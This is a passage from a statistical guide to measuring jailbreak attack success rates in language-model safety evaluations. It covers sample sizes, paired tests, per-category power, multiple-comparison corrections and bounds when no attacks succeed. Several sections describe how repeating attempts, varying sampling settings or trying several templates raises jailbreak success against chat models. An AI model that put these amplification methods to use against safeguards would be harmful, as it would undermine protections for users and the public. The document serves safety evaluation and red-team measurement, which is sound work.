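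Setting the temperature to zero can also change the ASR. If attacks had success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2/3, the ASR would be 33% at the normal temperature. If each attack always produced its more likely outcome at zero temperature, only the quarter with probabilities above one half would succeed. Miller's version of this example concerns correct answers, whose rate rises from 67% to 75%. This rule is too simple for long replies, but users who use the model at its normal temperature get randomly sampled replies.

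Wang's results on CRUXEval, a code-reasoning test, agree with the first of these points. Most of the noise came from differences between questions at a temperature of 0.2 and from chance in the answers at 0.8, while the total noise hardly changed.

When a multiple-choice answer is a single word, the tester can get the benefit of unlimited repeats from one run by reading the model's probability for that word directly, as Miller recommends. This method seldom helps with attacks, because the judge needs a whole reply to decide whether the model complied.

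### When only these attacks matter

All the requirements so far concern the wider population that a suite represents. If the developer wants to know only whether the ASR fell on these particular attacks, the choice of attacks is no longer a source of error and ω² drops out of the formula. With 50 attacks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error of the drop is:

√[0.225/(50 × 20)] = 1.5 percentage points

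The minimum detectable drop is 2.80 times the standard error, or about 4 points. For the wider population, the same 2,000 runs can detect a drop of about 7 points. More attempts at the same attacks would bring the 4-point figure towards zero, but the 7-point figure would never fall below about 6.

The better figure applies only to the attacks in the suite. If the new version refuses two attacks that always worked against the old one and treats the other 48 exactly as before, the ASR on the suite falls by 4 points, and 20 attempts per attack will usually be enough to detect that. But the developer may have patched only those two prompts. As evidence about attacks in general, two fixes and no breaks give a P value of 0.5 in the exact McNemar test.

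Wang accepts the narrow calculation when the items themselves are the goal, as in a driving theory test with published questions or a set of important unsolved problems. A list of known exploits that must stop working is similar. He argues that in most evaluations people care about the underlying ability, so leaving out the variation between questions is a mistake. A developer can easily make this mistake by running a whole suite five times and reporting the spread of the five ASRs as the margin of error. That spread reflects only the chance variation between repeated attempts at the same attacks.

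That spread is also a poor estimate of the chance variation within attacks. Wang compared it with an estimate that takes the variance of each item's outcomes and averages it over items. In his example, with 100 items and five runs, the estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the per-item estimate. Developers who rerun a suite should therefore keep the outcome of every attempt, even if they want only the fixed-suite figure.

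### Attempts are not extra attacks

Fifty attacks with 20 attempts each produce 1,000 outcomes but only 50 draws from the population of attacks. If the ASR is 40% and half the variance lies between attacks, the correct standard error is √[(0.12 + 0.12/20)/50], or 5.0 points. Software can easily produce an incorrect figure of √(0.24/1,000), or 1.5 points, by treating the outcomes as if they came from 1,000 attacks. The 1,000 outcomes estimate the population's ASR about as precisely as 95 separate attacks with one attempt each. Outcomes from attacks that share a template are also correlated, though usually less strongly.

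Miller rules out pooling several answers to one question because they are not independent. The remedy is to average each attack's attempts and calculate the standard error from those averages, so that n is the number of attacks.

Pooling repeated attempts is unsafe even when they are paired. A developer with 36 attacks and ten attempts at each might pair the old version's ten outcomes with the new version's ten and run McNemar's test on all 360 pairs. Suppose both versions have an overall ASR of 40% but differ on individual attacks, with a correlation of 0.9 between their success probabilities. The test would then find a significant difference about 15% of the time instead of 5%. With 100 attempts per attack, it would do so more than half the time. More attempts make the test more likely to detect a difference that comes from which 36 attacks are in the suite.

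### At least one success in k attempts

Some evaluators count an attack as successful if any of its attempts succeeds. For an attack with success probability x and k independent attempts, the probability of this is:

1 − (1 − x)^k

The chance that an attack works at least once over repeated attempts can be far higher than its attack success rate (ASR). An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts.

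The ASR alone does not determine the share of attacks that succeed at least once, because the formula applies to each attack separately. In the example of two versions with an ASR of 40%, that share after ten attempts is 99% for the version where every attack has a 0.4 probability of success, but only 40% for the version where each attack always succeeds or always fails. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If 40% of attacks always succeed against the old version and the rest always fail, while every attack succeeds against the new version 30% of the time, the ASR falls from 40% to 30% but the share that succeeds at least once in ten attempts rises from 40% to 97%.

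A less extreme case is the bimodal distribution that Wang fits to capability tests, in which half the variance lies within items. The fall from 40% to 30% per attempt then becomes a fall from 74% to 62% over ten attempts. The drop is slightly larger, but reducing ten attempts to one yes or no throws away information. An unpaired comparison needs 243 attacks per version to detect this drop, compared with 195 if the developer averages the ten attempts.

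An attacker who can retry freely needs only one success, so for some threats the right measure is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The comparison should use the same k for both versions and report it with the result.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which k differed between two attacks. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported success rates against a Llama 2 chat model of 89% for Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, and 31% for a method that adds an optimised string of characters to the request. Generation Exploitation had 392 attempts at each request (8 replies under each of 49 settings), and a scoring model then picked the most promising reply. The other method had one reply per request. Any request with even a 1% chance of success on one attempt would have at least a 98% chance of at least one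 success in 392 attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under every setting to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the repeats. For the larger of their two chat models, the ASR for a single attempt stayed near 20% under almost all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random. Higher temperatures lowered the success probability of many requests but raised others from practically zero to slightly above it. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but 49 attempts were enough for many of the requests with small probabilities to succeed at least once. A new version with a higher default temperature could therefore look unchanged on single-attempt ASR but much worse over repeated attempts.

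They then took the 160 requests from an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues and sent each one unaltered to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. In the earlier study, the best jailbreak had reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but it still gives reason to doubt that the jailbreaks added much to what repetition alone achieves.

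Changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports an example using 50 harmful requests and the open model Vicuna. Under the original rules, an attack that rewrites each request could generate up to 25 replies and succeeded on 64% of requests, while DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, had one reply and succeeded on 32%. When both could generate up to five replies, the rewriting attack succeeded on 16% of requests and DeepInception on 66%.

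Both differences would be statistically significant on McNemar's test however the two methods' successes overlapped, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though Nguyen and colleagues do not claim significance. The cause is less clear, because the revised rules also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, which changed the prompts it could explore. The reversal therefore reflects the arrangement of the attempts as well as their number. DeepInception's rise from 32% to 66% over five attempts is easier to interpret. If every request had a 32% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would have succeeded on 85% of requests. If every outcome were fixed, the rate would have stayed at 32%. The actual rate suggests that requests varied in difficulty but that many outcomes still depended on luck.

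The same study sent 50 plain requests to a Llama 2 chat model at an ordinary temperature. With one reply per request, none succeeded. With 100 replies per request, a language-model judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, while one of the researchers, reading the replies informally, estimated about 42%. A simple search for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, partly because it included incoherent replies that contained no refusal. Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would report a success for 39.5% of attacks after 50 independent attempts at each, even if none worked.

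Counting an attack as successful if any of several variants works has much the same effect as allowing repeated attempts. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested three templates for an attack that refines its prompts automatically. Against one model, the best template succeeded on 69% of 100 requests, while at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. They conclude that different templates expose different weaknesses. That may be true, but they did not test three tries with the best template, which might also have succeeded on more than 69% of requests.

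### Suites made of attacks that once worked

Red teams often build a suite from the attacks that worked on the current version and run it on the next one. The ASR on such a suite will fall even if the model has not changed, because some of the attacks worked only by luck (an effect called regression to the mean).

The size of the effect depends on how success probabilities are spread. Suppose they are uniform between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example. An attack with a high probability is more likely to enter the suite, in proportion to x, so the expected success rate on the next attempt is the average of x² divided by the average of x:

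(1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3

The old version's recorded ASR on the suite is 100%, because the suite includes only attacks that succeeded against that version. A rerun on the same version gives 67%. A developer who compared the new version's result with the recorded 100% would see a drop of 33 points even if the model had not changed.

In general, the repeat rate is p + v/p, where p is the ASR and v is the between-attack variance. If the old version has an ASR of 40% and half the variance in outcomes is between attacks, the repeat rate is 0.4 + 0.12/0.4, or 70%. Stricter entry rules reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. If success probabilities are uniformly distributed across attacks, those that succeeded three times out of three would succeed again 80% of the time, and those that succeeded ten times out of ten would succeed again 92% of the time.

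The remedy is to rerun the old version on the finished suite at the same time as the new one, and to leave the discovery attempts out of the comparison. If nothing has changed, both versions then have an expected ASR of 67% in the uniform case. In the main example, the new version's ASR on the selected suite would be about 55%. This is a drop of 15 points from the old version's rerun ASR of 70%, but it would look like a drop of 45 points if compared with the recorded 100%.

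That is still larger than the true drop of 10 points, because selection favours attacks that suit the old version. Suppose two versions were equally vulnerable overall, with a correlation of 0.9 between their success probabilities. On a suite of attacks chosen because they had succeeded against the old version, the two would score 70% and 67%. If the correlation were 0.5, they would score 70% and 55%, a false drop of 15 points. Rerunning the old version corrects for lucky attempts but could not remove this false drop. The team can correct for the choice of attacks by also keeping those that failed against the old version in the suite.

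## Why dozens of attacks per category miss moderate changes

A suite of 500 attacks is more than enough to detect the drop from 40% to 30%, which takes 354 attacks per version unpaired and 177 paired at ρ = 0.5. But developers often want a separate result for each type of harm, because a version that better resists requests for help with fraud may be no better at resisting requests for malware. If the suite divides its attacks evenly among ten harm categories, n in the formulas is only 50 for each category.

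### One category of fifty attacks

Suppose the ASR in one category falls from 40% to 30%. With a different set of 50 attacks for each version, power is only about 18%. If both versions are tested on the same 50 attacks and ρ = 0.5, the standard error of the drop falls from 9.5 points to 6.7 and power rises to 32%.

The paired figure is slightly too high because it uses a normal approximation. Adding up the exact probabilities of every combination of fixes and breaks gives 29% power for the mid-p test and 21% for the exact McNemar test.

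Now suppose the new version lowers the attack success rate by 10 points in each of the ten categories. On average, unpaired tests would find a significant drop in about two categories, and paired tests in about three. The developer might conclude that the update helped against two kinds of harm and did nothing for the other eight. The observed changes would also vary widely. In the unpaired comparison, the largest drop would average about 25 points, while the success rate in the worst category would appear to rise by about 5 points.

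To show that the update helped more with fraud than with malware, the developer has to compare the two drops directly. A significant drop for fraud and a non-significant one for malware are not enough. The difference between the drops has a larger standard error than either drop alone. If the ASR for fraud falls from 40% to 30% while the ASR for malware stays at 40%, an unpaired comparison of the drops needs 730 attacks per version in each category.

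### How many attacks real suites have per category

Many public suites have 50 attacks per category or fewer. *JailbreakBench* (2024) has ten categories of ten harmful behaviours each. The 160-prompt set that Chouldechova and colleagues examined also has ten per category. Chu, Liu and colleagues built that set in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), partly to avoid repetition, after finding 24 questions about bombs in the older AdvBench suite. Removing near-duplicates makes each prompt more informative but large categories harder to fill.

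*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) uses two suites with very different category sizes: SORRY-Bench, with 440 prompts in 44 categories, and BeaverTails-Eval, with 700 in 14. SimpleSafetyTests, which *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes as lightweight, has 100 prompts in five areas. *TukaBench* (2026) includes AfriJail, a set of 343 prompts in ten categories for testing models in African languages. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) sorts its prompts into six categories, and Kaur puts the total at 313 prompts. *HarmBench* (2024) has 510 harmful behaviours in seven categories, and 400 of those behaviours make up its text-only set.

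The largest suites are much bigger. *SafetyFlow* (2025) presents 23,446 prompts in 51 categories, assembled by AI agents. Anthropic's tests of single requests to its model Claude Mythos Preview used 5,000 prompts per category, and a harder set used 1,000, according to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the model's system card (Anthropic, 2026), a report on its capabilities and safety.

The table gives the minimum detectable drop from an ASR of 40% at several category sizes and lists each suite in the row closest to its category size. Where a suite's categories may differ in size, the number in brackets is the average.

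| Attacks per category | Unpaired (points) | Paired, ρ = 0.5 (points) | Suites of about this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | none | *JailbreakBench*, Chu and colleagues, SORRY-Bench |
| 25 | 32 | 25 | SimpleSafetyTests (20), AfriJail (34) |
| 50 | 24 | 18 | BeaverTails-Eval (50), StrongREJECT (52), HarmBench text set (57) |
| 100 | 18 | 13 | |
| 200 | 13 | 9 | |
| 500 | 8.5 | 6 | SafetyFlowBench (460) |
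| 1,000 | 6 | 4 | Mythos Preview, harder prompts |
| 5,000 | 2.7 | 1.9 | Mythos Preview, standard prompts |

Each figure is the drop for which the sample-size formula gives the number of attacks in that row. The developer can find it by trying different values for the new ASR. With 50 attacks per version, the unpaired drop of 24 points is a fall from 40% to 16%, so the new version has to stop more than half of the attacks that used to work.

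Small categories also lack power when the starting rate is lower. Kaur simulated the power of eight suites to detect a halving of the harm rate with a one-sided test. For a drop from 8% to 4%, half of the suites had adequate power with all their prompts pooled. The largest, a Chinese subset of the multiple-choice test SafetyBench, has 2,100 questions in seven categories of 300. Within one of those categories, power would be only about 66%. Kaur's reporting template has one entry per harm category, which would make this loss of power visible.

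*When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) tested adaptive attacks on a random sample of 50 HarmBench behaviours, including 13 on copyright but only five on harassment and bullying and three on general harm. Fifty behaviours can give a rough overall rate, but three or five are too few to draw any conclusion about a moderate change within a category.

### Recalculating the smallest cases

With ten attacks in a category, one success changes the measured ASR by 10 points, which is the whole drop in the main case. Even a measured fall from 40% to zero, or from four successes to none, is not significant. If chance alone divided the four successes between the two sets of ten attacks, all four would fall in the old version's set with probability 210/4,845, or 0.043. Fisher's exact test counts both directions, which doubles this to P = 0.087.

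With ten attacks per version, five successes against none would be significant (P = 0.033). But a version with a true ASR of 40% yields five or more successes only 37% of the time, so Fisher's test would have 37% power even if the new version stopped every attack. The table therefore lists no detectable drop for this size.

Pairing does not solve the problem. The exact McNemar test needs at least six fixes to reach significance, even with no breaks, so with ten attacks it would have 17% power to detect a new version that stopped every attack. The mid-p test needs five fixes and would have 37% power. The harassment category in *When Skills Meet Safety* has five behaviours, so the exact test could never give a significant result there.

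With 25 attacks per version, Fisher's test needs a drop of about 34.5 points, while the formula gives 32. In a paired comparison of 25 attacks, the mid-p test needs about 25.5 points, and the exact test needs about 30 even with no breaks. With 50 shared attacks, the mid-p test needs 18 points, as the formula predicts, and the exact test needs about 20. The formula is therefore accurate enough for 50 shared attacks if the developer plans to use the mid-p test, but for 25 or fewer the developer needs an exact calculation.

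Small categories also make rankings unreliable. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) gives "malicious use" the highest priority for defensive work, partly because its ASR against GPT-4 was 21.42%. The ASR for "information and safety" was 7.14%. These percentages match 6 and 2 successes in 28 attacks. If those were the counts, Fisher's test gives P = 0.25, so GPT-4's results alone would be weak evidence for ranking one category above the other. The study also cites high rates for malicious use against the other models it tested.

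### Testing ten categories at once

If nothing has changed and a developer tests ten separate categories at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of the ten categories has to reach P = 0.005. This raises the multiplier in the sample-size formula from 7.85 to 13.3, a factor of 1.7. In the main case, each category then needs 600 attacks per version unpaired, or 301 shared attacks at ρ = 0.5. With 50 attacks per category, power falls to about 4% unpaired and 9% paired, and the smallest detectable drop grows to 30 points unpaired and 23 paired.

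The factor grows slowly as more tests are added and was only 2.14 for the 45 comparisons discussed earlier. Kotawala notes that Holm's procedure, a less strict alternative, never needs a larger sample than Bonferroni's.

Holm's procedure sorts the P values from smallest to largest. With ten categories, it compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the third with 0.05/8 and so on, stopping at the first P value above its threshold. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. A developer planning a suite should still use the Bonferroni figure, because the smallest P value has to meet the same threshold under both methods.

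The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the declared changes. It compares the smallest of ten P values with 0.005, the second smallest with 0.010, the third with 0.015 and so on. It then finds the largest P value that is at or below its threshold and declares a change in that category and in every category with a smaller P value.

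Suppose the five smallest P values are 0.002, 0.0054, 0.009, 0.018 and 0.03, and the other five are all above 0.08:

| Method | Categories declared changed |
|---|---|
| No correction | 5 |
| Bonferroni | 1 |
| Holm | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 4 |

Holm's procedure suits a developer who will publish a claim about each category and wants all the claims to be right. Controlling the false discovery rate suits a first screening, after which the team will examine the flagged categories more closely.

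The developer also has to decide which tests to correct together. *Power-of-Two Leaky Integrate-and-Fire Neurons for Event-Driven Vision-Language-Action Inference* (2026), a study of robot-control models, applied Holm's procedure separately to groups of six and three comparisons and labelled another 16 exploratory. A developer can similarly choose the overall ASR in advance as the main result and treat the category results as exploratory.

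There is a good argument for not correcting when the aim is to find categories that have become worse, because a false alarm leads only to another test with new attacks, while a missed rise in attack success may reach users. Correction makes more sense for claims of improvement, because the developer has an incentive to find improvements.

### Why significant drops from small categories are too large

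With 50 attacks per version and a true drop of 10 points, an observed drop is significant in an unpaired test only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 19 points. Any significant drop is therefore at least about 1.9 times the true drop. Under the normal approximation, the average significant drop is about 24 points.

Pairing reduces the exaggeration. With 50 shared attacks at ρ = 0.5, an observed drop must exceed 13 points to be significant, and the significant drops average about 17.5 points. With 354 separate attacks per version or 177 shared ones, the threshold is 7 points and the average is 11.2. Some exaggeration remains at 80% power because the smallest observed drops still fall short of significance.

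An inflated estimate can make the next test too small. A developer who believed the 24-point drop would plan a follow-up to detect a fall from 40% to 16%, for which the formula would give 52 attacks per version. If the true drop is 10 points, the follow-up has about 19% power, so it will probably miss it, and the team may wonder why the improvement has disappeared.

Kotawala's resolution ratio is a quick check on sample size. It divides the number of test items by the number needed for 80% power to detect a true difference as large as the observed one. In the comparison with P = 0.049 described earlier, the ratio was only about one half. Kotawala acknowledges that the ratio adds no information beyond the P value, but it shows that a barely significant result comes from a test too small for the difference it found. The developer can get an unbiased estimate of the drop in a chosen category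 by running new attacks there and leaving out the first results.

### Showing that a version is no worse

A non-significant result does not show that two versions are equally resistant. If 20 of 50 attacks succeed against each version in an unpaired comparison, the observed drop is zero, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 19-point fall to a 19-point rise.

*EvoSafeHarness* ran only 30 harmless tasks in each of its 15 test conditions to check whether its defence made AI agents less useful. The Wilson intervals with and without the defence overlapped in every condition, and *EvoSafeHarness* describes the modest differences as consistent with chance. But the intervals would also overlap if agents completed 24 of 30 tasks without the defence and 18 with it. The average drop in task completion across all conditions, about 3 points, is better evidence that the defence did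 little harm than the 15 overlaps are.

A non-inferiority test checks whether any rise in ASR is smaller than a margin the developer chooses beforehand, which is the largest acceptable rise. The new version passes if the 95% interval for the change excludes any rise as large as the margin. A small suite produces a wide interval and the version fails, so the burden of proof falls on the developer.

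If both versions have a true ASR of 40%, the number of attacks needed for an 80% chance of passing is:

n per version = 7.85 × 2 × 0.24/margin²

A margin of 10 points requires 377 attacks per version, or 189 shared attacks at ρ = 0.5. A margin of 5 points requires 1,507 per version, or 754 shared. A developer who wants a separate guarantee for each category needs that many attacks in each one. Together, the 500 shared attacks can support a margin of about 6 points for the overall ASR.

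Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 says that the model "performs comparably" to Claude Opus 4.8 in evaluations of usage policy, user wellbeing, child safety, and bias and integrity. To test a claim like this formally, an evaluator has to set a margin in both directions and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference in ASR lies within it. For a margin of 5 points either way at an ASR of 40%, that takes about 2,018 attacks per version, or 1,009 if both versions face the same attacks and their outcomes are correlated at ρ = 0.5.

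No formula sets the margin. A wide margin makes the test easy to pass, and small increases in ASR can add up to a large one over a series of versions that each pass. If each of five releases raised the ASR by 4 points, all five could pass with a margin of 5 points, and the total increase would be 20 points. Comparing every release with the same older version prevents this.

### Pooling the categories

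The easiest remedy is to analyse all the attacks together. With the 500 shared attacks, the developer can detect an overall drop of about 6 points at ρ = 0.5, compared with 18 points in a single category. But the overall ASR doesn't show which categories changed. For example, if the ASR falls from 40% to 25% in nine categories and rises from 40% to 75% in the tenth, the overall ASR falls from 40% to 30%, the same as in the main case.

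According to *Section 8*, Mythos Preview gave harmless replies to 97.84% of single harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Almost all of the 1.4-point gap came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 failed less than 5% of the time.

In an unpaired comparison, detecting the overall change would take about 1,090 prompts per version, but detecting a rise from 5% to 25% in the one category would take only about 47. A suite of 500 prompts would therefore probably miss the overall change, while 50 prompts in that category would probably be enough to detect the rise there. Pooling helps when the categories change together, but works badly when one changes a lot and the others hardly change.

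A pooled ASR also gives more weight to larger categories. The developer can instead choose weights that reflect how serious each harm is, but unequal weights make the estimate less precise. If one of ten equally sized categories gets half of the total weight and the other nine share the rest, the 500 attacks give only as much precision as about 180 equally weighted ones, and the minimum detectable drop rises from 6 to about 10 points.

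### Stratified analysis

A stratified analysis compares the versions within each category and then combines the results. The usual method for yes-or-no outcomes is the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test. It prevents a false result when the two versions face different mixes of categories, which can happen when their rates are reported separately.

Stratifying by category can also reduce the number of attacks needed in an unpaired comparison if the categories differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose the ASR falls from 10% to 5% in categories containing half of the attacks, and from 70% to 55% in the rest. The overall ASR still falls from 40% to 30%, but removing the variation between categories reduces the number of attacks needed per version from 354 to 234. If all the categories had the same ASR, stratifying would not reduce the number.

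Stratifying by category usually helps little in a paired comparison, because comparing the versions attack by attack already removes differences in difficulty. McNemar's test is a Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test in which every attack is its own category. Even with stratification, a rise in one category can cancel a fall in another.

How widely the result applies depends on whether the categories are the only ones of interest. Kotawala compared two models whose accuracy differed by 6.6 points on MMLU-Pro, with the gap concentrated in some of the test's 14 subjects. He calculated that detecting the gap takes 432 questions if all the questions are treated as independent, and 13,621 if the differences between subjects are taken into account. The larger figure is appropriate if the subjects are a sample from a wider range. A developer whose ten categories cover the whole policy can treat them as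 fixed.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between ten separate estimates and one overall estimate. It moves each category's observed drop towards the average drop, and moves it further when the category's own result is less precise. The share of its own deviation from the average that a category keeps is:

variance of the true drops/(variance of the true drops + squared standard error)

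Suppose the true drops vary between categories with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each observed drop has a standard error of 6.7 points, as with 50 shared attacks. Partial pooling then keeps 25/(25 + 45), or about 36%, of each category's difference from the average. If the average drop is 10 points and one category shows 24, its partially pooled estimate is 10 + 0.36 × 14, or about 15 points. The typical error of these estimates is about 4 points instead of 6.7, provided the average and standard deviation of the true drops are known accurately. Partial pooling also corrects much of the exaggeration in the categories with the largest observed drops.

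To estimate how much the true drops vary, the developer can subtract the squared standard error from the variance of the observed drops. If the ten observed drops had a standard deviation of 8.4 points, this would give 8.4² − 6.7², or about 25. With only ten categories, the estimate is rough and can be negative. If it is negative, the developer normally sets it to zero and pools completely.

Partial pooling can also hide a category that has become worse. If one category showed a rise of 10 points while the average drop was 10, the same calculation would turn that rise into an estimated drop of about 3 points. This is reasonable if the true drops follow a bell-shaped curve, because such a rise would then usually be due to chance, but it is wrong for a case like Mythos Preview, where one category moved far more than the rest. A developer can use partial pooling to estimate the size of an improvement,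 but should look for worsened categories in the raw results.

### Fewer categories or more attacks

The developer can also merge similar categories. The table shows what 500 shared attacks can detect from an ASR of 40% at ρ = 0.5, before and after a Bonferroni correction for the number of categories:

| Categories | Attacks in each | Minimum detectable drop | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 18 points | 23 points |
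| 5 | 100 | 13 points | 16 points |
| 2 | 250 | 8.5 points | 9.3 points |
| 1 | 500 | 6 points | 6 points |

Merging categories works best for harms that the same safeguard covers, such as several kinds of fraud, because their ASRs are likely to move together. The developer has to choose the groups before seeing the results, since it is easy to find a grouping afterwards that makes a change look significant. The developer could instead give the most serious category 177 attacks and divide the remaining 323 among the other nine, but those would have about 36 each, enough to detect only very large changes.

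Detecting a 10-point drop in each of the ten categories takes 1,770 shared attacks in total, or 3,010 with the Bonferroni correction. If writing new attacks is most of the work, repeating each attack may take less effort. Under the favourable assumptions used earlier for repeats, 54 attacks per category, each tried five times on each version, would be enough without the correction.

### What small categories can do

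A few dozen attacks are often enough to find a weakness. If 10% of the attacks of some kind succeed, 10 independent attacks will produce at least one success about 65% of the time, 25 will do so 93% of the time, and 50 more than 99% of the time. One reproducible success shows that the model is capable of the harmful behaviour. Kaur points out that no number of failed attacks can prove that it is incapable.

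A small suite can also show whether particular known attacks still work. Chouldechova and colleagues call such a result a descriptive statement, as opposed to an inferential claim about a wider population.

Small suites can still detect very large drops. *EvoSafeHarness* used 70 shared attacks in each of its 15 conditions, and the exact McNemar test found a significant drop in 13 of them. The average drop was about 36 points, far above the roughly 15-point drop from 40% that 70 shared attacks can detect at ρ = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues used 100 shared requests per comparison, and even the smaller drops were clear, such as a fall from 42% to 17% (P ≈ 0.00001).

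New models sometimes improve by that much. OpenAI's *path to astra*, an account of the safety work before GPT-6 Astra's release, says that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every unrefused request counts as a successful attack, the ASR fell from 41% to 8.5%. An unpaired comparison could detect this drop with about 24 requests per version, or 30 with the continuity correction.

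## Success rates near zero

A version that already stops 98% of attacks has no room for a drop of 30 points. Halving its attack success rate takes it from 2% to 1%, a drop of one point. This can still be worth having, since it prevents 10,000 successes in every million attacks. But it is a tenth of the drop in the main case, and the sample-size formula squares the drop:

n per version = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099)/0.01² = 2,316

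Detecting a drop from 2% to 1% takes more than six times the 354 attacks per version needed in the main case, a drop from 40% to 30%. The sum of the two variances is about a fifteenth as large, which lowers the requirement, but the squared drop is a hundred times smaller, which raises it by more. A drop from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 attacks per version.

### Seventy successes, whatever the rate

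When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the variance p(1 − p) is almost equal to p. If the new version's ASR is half the old one's, the two variances add up to about 1.5p and the drop is 0.5p:

n per version = 7.85 × 1.5p/(0.5p)² = 47.1/p

With 47.1/p attacks against each version, the developer expects about 47 successes against the old version and half as many against the new one. The total is about 70, regardless of p.

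| Fall in ASR | Attacks per version | Expected successes, both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 20% | 79 | 47 |
| 10% to 5% | 432 | 65 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,316 | 69 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,670 | 70 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,050 | 71 |

When successes are rare, the many failures carry little information, and the test depends on how the successes divide between the versions. If both versions face the same number of attempts, the expected split is even when they are equally resistant. If the new version's success rate is half the old one's, two-thirds of the successes are expected to come from the old version. Distinguishing these two splits takes about 70 successes across both versions, however many attempts are needed to produce them.

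Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* includes a similar "Rule of 50", which it credits to the statistician Gerald van Belle. The derivation gives 47 events in the control group, which the guide rounds up to 50. The guide then requires the same number of events in the treatment group, which cannot be right, because a treatment that halves the risk would leave only about 25 events there.

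Detecting a smaller proportional drop takes many more successes. The drop from 40% to 30% is a reduction of one quarter, and at low rates, detecting a one-quarter drop takes about 385 successes across both versions. From a starting rate of 2%, that means about 10,800 attacks per version.

A developer who does not know the old rate can run new attacks in equal numbers on each version until the two together have produced 70 successes, then test whether the successes are split evenly between the versions. This stopping rule does not add false alarms, because it does not depend on which version has more successes. The developer still needs to limit the number of attacks, since at a very low rate the test might never reach 70 successes.

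When failures are rare, even a large relative difference between two rates can be inconclusive. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, models fell below a minimum safety standard in 6 of 72 cases under one condition and 1 of 72 under another. The first rate is six times the second, but Fisher's exact test gives P = 0.116, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points. *PresenceBench* rightly treats the gap as a hypothesis to test, since it rests on only seven failures.

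### The best case for pairing

Pairing reduces the required sample size most when every attack that succeeds against the new version also succeeded against the old one. For a fall from 2% to 1%, the requirement is then 7.85 × 0.99/0.01, or about 780 attacks, a third of the number needed without pairing.

The result then depends on about eight discordant attacks, too few to trust the normal curve. Four fixes and no breaks count as significant under the normal version of McNemar's test (P = 0.046), although a fair coin gives four identical tosses one time in eight. The three versions of the test described by Fagerland and colleagues have quite different power with 780 attacks:

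| Test | Fixes needed if there are no breaks | Power with 780 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 6 | 79% |
| Mid-p | 5 | 89% |
| Normal curve | 4 | 95% |

The exact test reaches 80% at about 790 attacks, so the formula happens to be nearly right for it.

The best case of 780 attacks assumes no breaks. If 1.2% of attacks are fixes and 0.2% are breaks, the requirement rises to about 1,090. Breaks are likely whenever successes depend partly on chance. Suppose the old version's 2% success rate comes from 4% of the attacks in the suite, each of which works half the time, and the new version halves their chance of working. Trying each attack once on each version then produces 1.5% fixes and 0.5% breaks on average, which raises the requirement to about 1,560, even though no attack is more likely to work on the new version. A developer with no evidence about breaks should therefore plan for well over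 780 attacks.

### What zero successes show

If a version's true ASR is p, the probability that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 6% after 50 attacks with no successes, and about 1% after 300. Both figures come from the rule of three, which approximates the bound as 3/n, where n is the number of attacks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples above 30. Columbia University's guide misstates it by saying that 20 trials without an adverse event leave a 15% chance of one. The 15% is roughly the highest rate that the data do not rule out, and the true rate could be far lower.

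These are one-sided bounds. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, which raises the upper limit for 0 of 50 to 7.1%. Bowyer and colleagues consider this interval, known as the exact or Clopper–Pearson interval, too wide in general, but for 0 of 50 its upper limit matches the Wilson interval's to one decimal place.

When no attacks succeed, the lower limit on ASR is always zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calls such a limit trivial. If neither version has any successful attacks, the results therefore cannot show which has the lower ASR. If 300 attacks all fail against both versions, the old version's true ASR could be 0.9% and the new one's 0.01%, or the reverse. McNemar's formula divides zero by zero in this case, and Fagerland and colleagues set the P value to 1. Different upper limits do not rank the versions either. If the old version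 stopped all of 50 attacks and the new one all of 300, the new version's upper limit is lower only because it faced more attacks.

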